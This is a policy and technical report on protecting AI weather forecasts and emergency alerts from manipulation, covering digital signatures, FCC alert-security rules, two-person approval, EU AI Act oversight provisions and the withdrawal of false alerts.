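Delaying the use of AI forecasts would also lead to deaths if they are more accurate. The figures of Shrader and colleagues imply about 7.3 deaths in a region of 10 million people for each degree Celsius by which the forecast for a very hot day is too cool. An attack that made one such forecast 2 °C too cool could therefore cause about 15 deaths. Suppose an AI model reduced the error in forecasts that were too cool by 0.1 °C on 20 very hot days a year. It would prevent 7.3 × 0.1 × 20 ≈ 15 deaths a year, so the region would be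 better off with the model unless such attacks succeeded more than once a year. Both the improvement and the number of days are assumptions, and an attack that hid a hurricane could kill far more people, but the comparison shows why a small risk of manipulation does not by itself justify waiting.

ECMWF and NOAA now use AI models every day, which partly settles the question. Both still run physics-based models alongside them, which preserves an independent forecast and makes it harder to hide a storm. The objections of Imgrund and colleagues apply most strongly to a centre that plans to switch those models off to save money, or to replace data assimilation with a model that reads observations directly. Before doing either, a centre could have its own testers feed falsified satellite readings into a copy of the complete system and measure how much one satellite's readings would have to be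 altered to corrupt the forecast. It already has the assimilation software, archived observations and models needed for the test.

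## Authenticating, checking and withdrawing alerts

Even if a weather centre keeps false data out of its forecasts, someone can still send a warning in its name. A digital signature lets a receiver check who sent a message and whether anyone has changed it since. The signature cannot show whether the warning is true, so agencies also need people to check alerts before they go out and a quick way to withdraw false ones.

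### How a digital signature works

The sender has a secret private key and a matching public key that anyone may know. Its software computes a hash of the message, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character changes, and combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. The receiver computes the hash of the message that arrived and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash.

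RSA, a widely used method, does this with remainders. Suppose that the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, the private key is 7 and the hash is 4. The sender raises the hash to the power of 7, divides by 33 and uses the remainder as the signature:

4⁷ mod 33 = 16.

The receiver raises the signature to the power of 3 and takes the remainder again:

16³ mod 33 = 4.

The result matches the hash, so the signature is valid. If someone had changed the message in transit and its hash were now 5, the two would differ. Anyone could work out this private key by factoring 33 into 3 × 11, but real keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which no existing computer can factor in a useful time.

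An attacker could still record a signed alert and replay it later. In 2014, American stations relayed the tones of an old national test. If those tones had been signed, the signature would have been valid, and only a check of the date could have shown that the alert was old. The codes that stations relay by radio do not include the year, so in *Modernization of the Nation’s Alerting Systems* (2026) the FCC asks whether a signature should cover the year.

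### From the sensor to the broadcaster

Operators could add signatures at four points in the warning chain:

| Link | What a signature would stop | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor to data centre | readings that someone alters or inserts on the way | a heated thermometer, or false readings from a satellite's own operator |
| Weather agency to weather agency | altered observations and forecast files | errors that were in the data before the agency signed them |
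| Alert originator to broadcaster | alerts from impostors | alerts from a stolen account |
| Mobile network to phone | forged cell broadcasts | a false station that keeps real alerts from arriving |

Signing seismic readings at the sensor would have prevented the Athens team from altering them in transit unnoticed. An ordinary computer checks a signature in less than a millisecond, so signing would not noticeably delay an earthquake warning, though it would use some of a field sensor's battery. Most satellites already in orbit cannot add signing. Signatures would also let a small weather service that starts its own AI model from ECMWF's estimate of the atmosphere confirm that the file is the one ECMWF produced.

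The receiver also has to know which key belongs to which agency. The World Meteorological Organization keeps a public register of each country's official alerting authorities, which shows who may issue warnings but does not authenticate individual warnings.

More than 2,000 American authorities send alerts through IPAWS, a platform that the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) runs. They must sign their alerts, and IPAWS signs everything it passes on over the internet. Broadcasters must reject an internet alert with an invalid signature but may broadcast one with no signature, so a forger can leave the signature out. The FCC allowed this in 2018 because many state and local authorities were not yet using IPAWS or signing their alerts. It now proposes to end the exception. In the nationwide test of 2023, only 23 of 20,682 participants reported a problem with the signature, which suggests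 that the change would block few genuine alerts sent through IPAWS.

Alerts that stations relay to one another by radio are harder to sign, because they travel as audible tones that carry little data. In 2018 an FCC advisory council calculated that a signature with a 2,048-bit key, sent twice, would add 8.6 seconds to an alert. If four stations in a chain each added a signature, the total delay would be 34 seconds. A 64-byte signature, a quarter of the length, would take about two seconds per station. The FCC also asks whether to prepare for quantum computers, which could break today's signatures. ML-DSA, a standard signature method designed to resist them, needs at least 2,420 bytes, which would take about 80 seconds to send at the same rate.

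Each station would also need an up-to-date certificate, the file that links a public key to its owner, for every source it monitors. Certificates typically expire after a year, and renewing them requires the internet. Broadcasters value the radio relay because it works when the internet does not, but a station that lost its connection in a disaster might reject a genuine alert because it had an old certificate.

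The AWARN Alliance, which promotes emergency information on newer digital television, wants signatures on both internet and radio alerts. According to TV Technology's *AWARN Alliance Addresses 3.0, Authentication, Geotargeting, Symbology In FCC Filing*, the alliance would temporarily exempt radio alerts from the National Weather Service, which may not be ready as soon as broadcasters. The weather service issues the vast majority of radio alerts, so most would at first remain unsigned. The alliance considers signatures most urgent for national emergency messages, evacuation orders and radiation warnings, because a forgery could do great harm. These alerts are also rare enough to make a gradual start practical.

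### A 64-byte signature for phones

The University of Colorado Boulder team that forged presidential alerts in the laboratory has proposed adding a 64-byte signature to each phone alert. Its later article, *Securing the Wireless Emergency Alerts System*, explains that the standards body 3GPP deliberately left out authentication to maximise coverage. In tests with nine phone models, forged alerts appeared even when the phone and the base station had failed to authenticate each other.

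Signed alerts would keep this coverage, because a phone can check a signature without replying to the network. The signature would also fit. At seven bits per character, an American alert of the maximum 360 characters takes up 315 bytes, and the signature would make it 20% longer. It would make the 90-character version that older networks need 81% longer. In the 2023 test, 2.2% of devices could display only that version, which the FCC proposes to retire.

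The keys are a bigger obstacle than the size. Every phone would need the public key of whoever signs the alerts, a secure way to replace it if someone stole the private key, and the keys of other countries for when its owner travels. Old phones could not check signatures at all. If new phones also displayed unsigned alerts, for example from a country that had not introduced signatures, forgers could leave the signature out, as they can with broadcasters. If new phones rejected unsigned alerts, visitors to such a country might miss a real warning.

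Phone makers, mobile companies and governments would have to make these changes together, and nobody has required them to. When the FCC asked in 2022 about protecting phones from false base stations, no respondent supported a rule. AT&T and the industry association CTIA preferred to leave it to international standards, and another industry group doubted that such an attack could realistically succeed. 3GPP published a study with several possible solutions in 2023 but has not updated it since. In June 2026, the FCC decided not to require action and encouraged 3GPP to turn its ideas into recommendations.

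The FCC also pointed out that nobody had reported a successful forged broadcast of American phone alerts. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because forged broadcasts leave little trace. In the same order, it dropped a proposal that would have required broadcasters and mobile companies to report break-ins, since the cybersecurity agency CISA is preparing its own reporting rules.

### What the FCC requires and what it proposes

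The FCC adopted the order, numbered FCC 26-38, on 25 June 2026 by Radio Ink's count with three votes to none. Only its rules on equipment security are binding:

| Measure | Status | Deadline | FCC's cost estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong passwords, security updates and firewalls for broadcasters | required | 29 September 2026 | up to $26 million a year |
| Rejecting unsigned internet alerts | proposed | 12 months after publication of a final rule | part of $13 million, once |
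| Universal identifier for phone alerts | proposed | 36 months after publication of a final rule | part of $39.5 million, once |
| Signatures on alerts relayed by radio | open question | none | none |

The order gave two start dates, 60 and 90 days after official publication. A later correction confirmed 60 days, according to Broadcast Law Blog's *New Security Obligations for Broadcasters Required by September 29*.

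Radio and television stations, cable systems and satellite services must now change default passwords before they use a device. New passwords must have at least 15 characters, contain no dictionary words and not be used elsewhere, although operators may use another sufficiently secure login method instead. Operators must also install security updates promptly and use a firewall or a separate network so that only authorised people and devices can manage the equipment remotely. The rules cover the alert device, the link from the studio to the transmitter, and any remotely managed equipment that can insert content into the programme. In September the FCC published answers to common questions that narrowed which equipment the password rule covers, according to *FCC Answers FAQ On EAS Cybersecurity Changes* (Hormell, 2026).

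These measures resemble voluntary goals that CISA sets for all critical infrastructure, such as changing default passwords before connecting a device and keeping as few devices as possible on the public internet. Advice alone had not been enough to secure all alert devices. FEMA warned in August 2022 that some outdated devices could let intruders send false alerts, but in the nationwide test 14 months later, about 23% of devices still had outdated software or were models that no longer received regular updates. A group representing small stations had found 730 servers that exposed an alert device's login page to the internet.

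The annual cost estimate assumes ten hours of work at each of 25,800 broadcasters and other operators, or about $1,000 per operator. The FCC argues that the rules would pay for themselves if they prevented a disruption of 0.00009% of the US economy, but it does not estimate how much disruption they would prevent. A better argument for the rules is that they address the weaknesses behind the zombie broadcasts of 2013 and the radio hijackings of 2025.

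Signatures on internet alerts would not have stopped those radio hijackings, because the intruders played the tones as part of the programme without sending an alert through the official system. The new rules also do not protect the authorities that write the alerts. The FCC has no responsibility for IPAWS, so the rules would not cover an intruder who used an official's account, as happened in Brazil. The FCC also left out multi-factor authentication, which it had proposed in 2022. A 15-character password is hard to guess, but its owner can still reveal it to a fraudster.

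The universal identifier is meant to prevent duplicate alerts rather than forged ones. Mobile companies currently number alerts in their own ways, and one uses different numbers on each generation of its network. A phone that switches networks may therefore sound the same alert twice, as probably happened during the 2025 Los Angeles fires. IPAWS already gives each alert a unique number, but that number is too long to broadcast efficiently and would have to be shortened.

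A 16-bit short version would have 65,536 possible values. If ten different alerts reached a phone within a day, the chance that two shared a value would be about 45/65,536, or 1 in 1,500. If two did, the phone would suppress the later one as a duplicate. With 32 bits, the chance would fall to about 1 in 95 million. An identifier meant to reduce unnecessary alarms could therefore cause missed warnings if it is too short.

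The FCC estimates that all its proposals, including several unrelated to security, would have a one-time cost of no more than $52.5 million. This excludes replacing radio equipment if signatures on relayed alerts required it. The Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *MBA, other associations file EAS modernization reply comments with FCC* reports that broadcasters' associations from all 50 states want a "measured, technically informed process" for authentication and further work before any universal identifier. The nationwide test that FEMA scheduled for 17 November 2026 should provide newer figures on signature failures. Stations have until 4 January 2027 to file their final reports, according to TV Technology's *FCC Releases More Details on Nationwide EAS Test*.

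### When a false warning has a valid signature

An alert platform that signs whatever a logged-in official sends will also sign messages from an intruder logged in as that official. If signing required a key stored on a card or token that the official had to insert, a stolen password alone would not be enough. This would help less against an intruder who controls the official's computer, as the intruders in Ukraine did, because the intruder could wait until the official inserted it.

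Certificates could limit the damage by stating where their owner may issue warnings. If Brazil's phone companies had checked such certificates, they could have refused alerts for Rio de Janeiro from accounts valid only in Pará. The check would have to run outside the alert platform, so that an intruder who had bypassed the platform's own limits could not switch off the check as well.

Authentication doesn't protect against a corrupted forecast, because the authorized official then signs the false warning with a valid key. The signature may even make the warning more convincing to people who assume that an authentic warning is true. Finding the error requires comparing the forecast with independent evidence, which takes time.

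### Checking an alert before it goes out

A second forecaster adds little by looking at the same corrupted map, so the reviewer should start from a different source. For a hurricane, forecasters have hours or days to compare models, rerun the forecast or wait for aircraft measurements. For a tornado or flash flood, they may have only a few minutes, which is enough to look at the radar or phone a local observer but not to rerun a large physics-based model.

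There is no time for a person to approve an earthquake alert before it is sent. When ShakeAlert issued its first message about the Willits earthquake, the S-waves had travelled 19 km. If a seismologist had taken ten seconds to approve the message, the waves would have travelled 54 km, and the area without any warning would have been nearly eight times as large. The FCC already lets mobile companies skip the most precise geographic targeting for earthquake alerts, presumably because that targeting takes time. People can therefore review an earthquake system only in advance, by testing its thresholds and its response to faulty stations, or afterwards, by correcting what it has sent.

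Many agencies could require two people to approve an alert. Hawaii's emergency agency introduced this rule after its false missile alert. The rule protects well against one person's mistake but less reliably against intruders. The intruders in Brazil had two accounts, so they might have approved their own alerts unless the second approval had to come from another office or a separate device. A small agency may also have only one person on duty at night. If the system sent the alert anyway after a few minutes without an answer, an intruder could send a false alert without a second approval.

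Let N be the number of true alerts a year, d the delay that a second approval adds to each, and c the average number of deaths that each minute of delay causes. If the rule stops F false alerts a year, each of which would have killed H people, it saves lives on balance when

F × H > N × d × c.

Suppose that an agency sends 100 true alerts a year, that a second approval delays each one by two minutes, and that one person dies for every 200 minutes of delay. Requiring the approval would then cause one death a year. No hijacked alert is known to have killed anyone, so for sudden dangers the requirement would be hard to justify by deaths alone, although this calculation leaves out fear and lost trust. For a hurricane evacuation two days ahead, a two-minute delay would cause practically no deaths. An agency could therefore require a second approval for slow hazards and for unusual alerts, such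 as one for an area where the sender has never issued a warning.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act sets rules for cybersecurity and human oversight, but mainly for uses it classifies as high-risk. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their results. Where appropriate, this includes measures against poisoned training data, tampered pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model fail, which together cover most of the attacks on weather models. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be made aware of the tendency to trust a machine too much.

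Mahendran and colleagues state in their white paper for ECMWF that the Act does not specifically regulate weather forecasting. Its list of high-risk uses indeed mentions neither forecasts nor public warnings. The closest entries are systems that rank emergency calls or dispatch rescuers, and safety components in the operation of road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and water, gas, heating and electricity supplies. A general forecasting model is none of these, but if an electricity company built one into a system that automatically protects its grid, the combined system might count as high-risk. The voluntary codes of conduct that Mahendran and colleagues propose would therefore fill a gap for public warnings, though not necessarily for every use of a forecast.

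Even if the Act did cover earthquake warnings, it would not require someone to approve each alert, because the oversight it requires depends on the system's risks, autonomy and context. It requires confirmation by two people only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd.

### Withdrawing a false alert

The Common Alerting Protocol, the standard format for internet alerts, has separate message types for updates and cancellations, both of which refer to the earlier alert. A cancellation stops the network from repeating the alert but doesn't remove it from phones that have already shown it. In Hawaii, the agency cancelled the missile alert within minutes but took 38 minutes to send people a correction. A useful withdrawal therefore includes a new message that sounds on the same phones and states plainly that there is no danger. Agencies can write this message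 in advance, and they need a way to send it even if they have shut down the platform the intruder used.

Mobile companies differ in how often they repeat an alert. In 2021, AT&T told the FCC that it repeated alerts every 60 seconds, while Verizon said it repeated them only once, after a minute. The FCC proposes that all companies repeat each alert every minute until it expires. A false alert would then keep reaching people who entered the area until somebody cancelled it, but the correction would also reach people who arrived later.

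Cancellations need as much protection as alerts, because an intruder who can send one can withdraw a genuine warning. An agency can also withdraw a genuine warning by mistake if it suspects that the forecast behind it was corrupted. The rule for issuing a warning also applies to keeping one in force. If a warning causes the same disruption whether or not the event happens, and in a real event prevents four times as much harm as the disruption causes, the agency should keep it in force as long as the chance of the event is at least one in four. An agency that knows it never sent an alert can withdraw it as soon as it has checked that there is no real danger. If it only suspects the forecast, it would usually do better to send an update saying that it is checking the threat and that people should stay ready to act.
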